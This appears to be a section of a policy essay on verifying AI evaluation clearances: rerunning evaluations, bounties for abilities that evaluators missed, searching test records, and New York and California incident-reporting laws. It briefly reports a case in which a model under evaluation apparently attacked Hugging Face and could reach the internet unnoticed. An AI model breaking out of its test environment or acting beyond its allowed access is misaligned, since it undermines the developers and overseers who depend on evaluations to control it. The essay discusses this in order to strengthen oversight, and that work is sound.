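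A developer can, at little expense, rerun the evaluations that cleared a model if it still runs that model. Outsiders can rerun them on any public model, though safeguards may block the attempt, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun them on an open-weight model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers seldom explain their clearances. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which clearances are weak without repeating the evaluations. DeepMind acknowledges that evaluations can't run constantly, but a developer could promise to rerun them whenever new software raises a related score by a stated amount.

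Rewards would bring more people into the search for missed abilities. Software companies already pay strangers who report security flaws, and some AI developers pay for ways round their safeguards. A reward for missed abilities would go to anyone who got a cleared model to do something its evaluators had concluded it couldn't. The sponsor would pay only for demonstrations it could reproduce, so false claims would be easy to reject. However, the reward would also pay people to draw out dangerous skills. Finders would need to report privately, and the developer would need to promise not to close their accounts or sue them. The reward would also have to compete with what a criminal would pay for the same discovery.

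Developers can also search their test records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the attack on Hugging Face. The search needs no new experiments, but staff have to keep full records and read them, or have software flag the suspicious ones. Records can reveal a model that reached the internet unnoticed. They can also weaken an alarm by showing that a success came from a faulty set-up, as with the badly configured router in Zero Energy. Developers should also let outsiders read records from any date. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read its records, but only from certain dates.

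### What the law makes developers report

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York will require a report within 72 hours starting 1 January 2027, when a similar Illinois law that also requires independent compliance audits takes effect. Unlike the White House's October demand for incident reports, New York's law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

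Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The public can report suspected incidents too.

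In the Hugging Face case, if the rule had depended only on the company's own conclusion, OpenAI would have had nothing to report on 27 June, when its staff let the evaluation continue. Under New York's wording about reasonable belief, a regulator could argue that the staff already knew enough to require a report. Even then, the report would describe an event, and investigators would still have to compare it with the evaluators' conclusions about the model. Lawmakers could make that easier by requiring each report to include the latest verdict on the model.

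None of these incident duties would expose a false alarm, since a harmless model that stays withheld causes no incident. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, currently every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that the public never sees. But the public transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so a developer that shelved a model in New York in 2027, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, would apparently owe the public no report on it.
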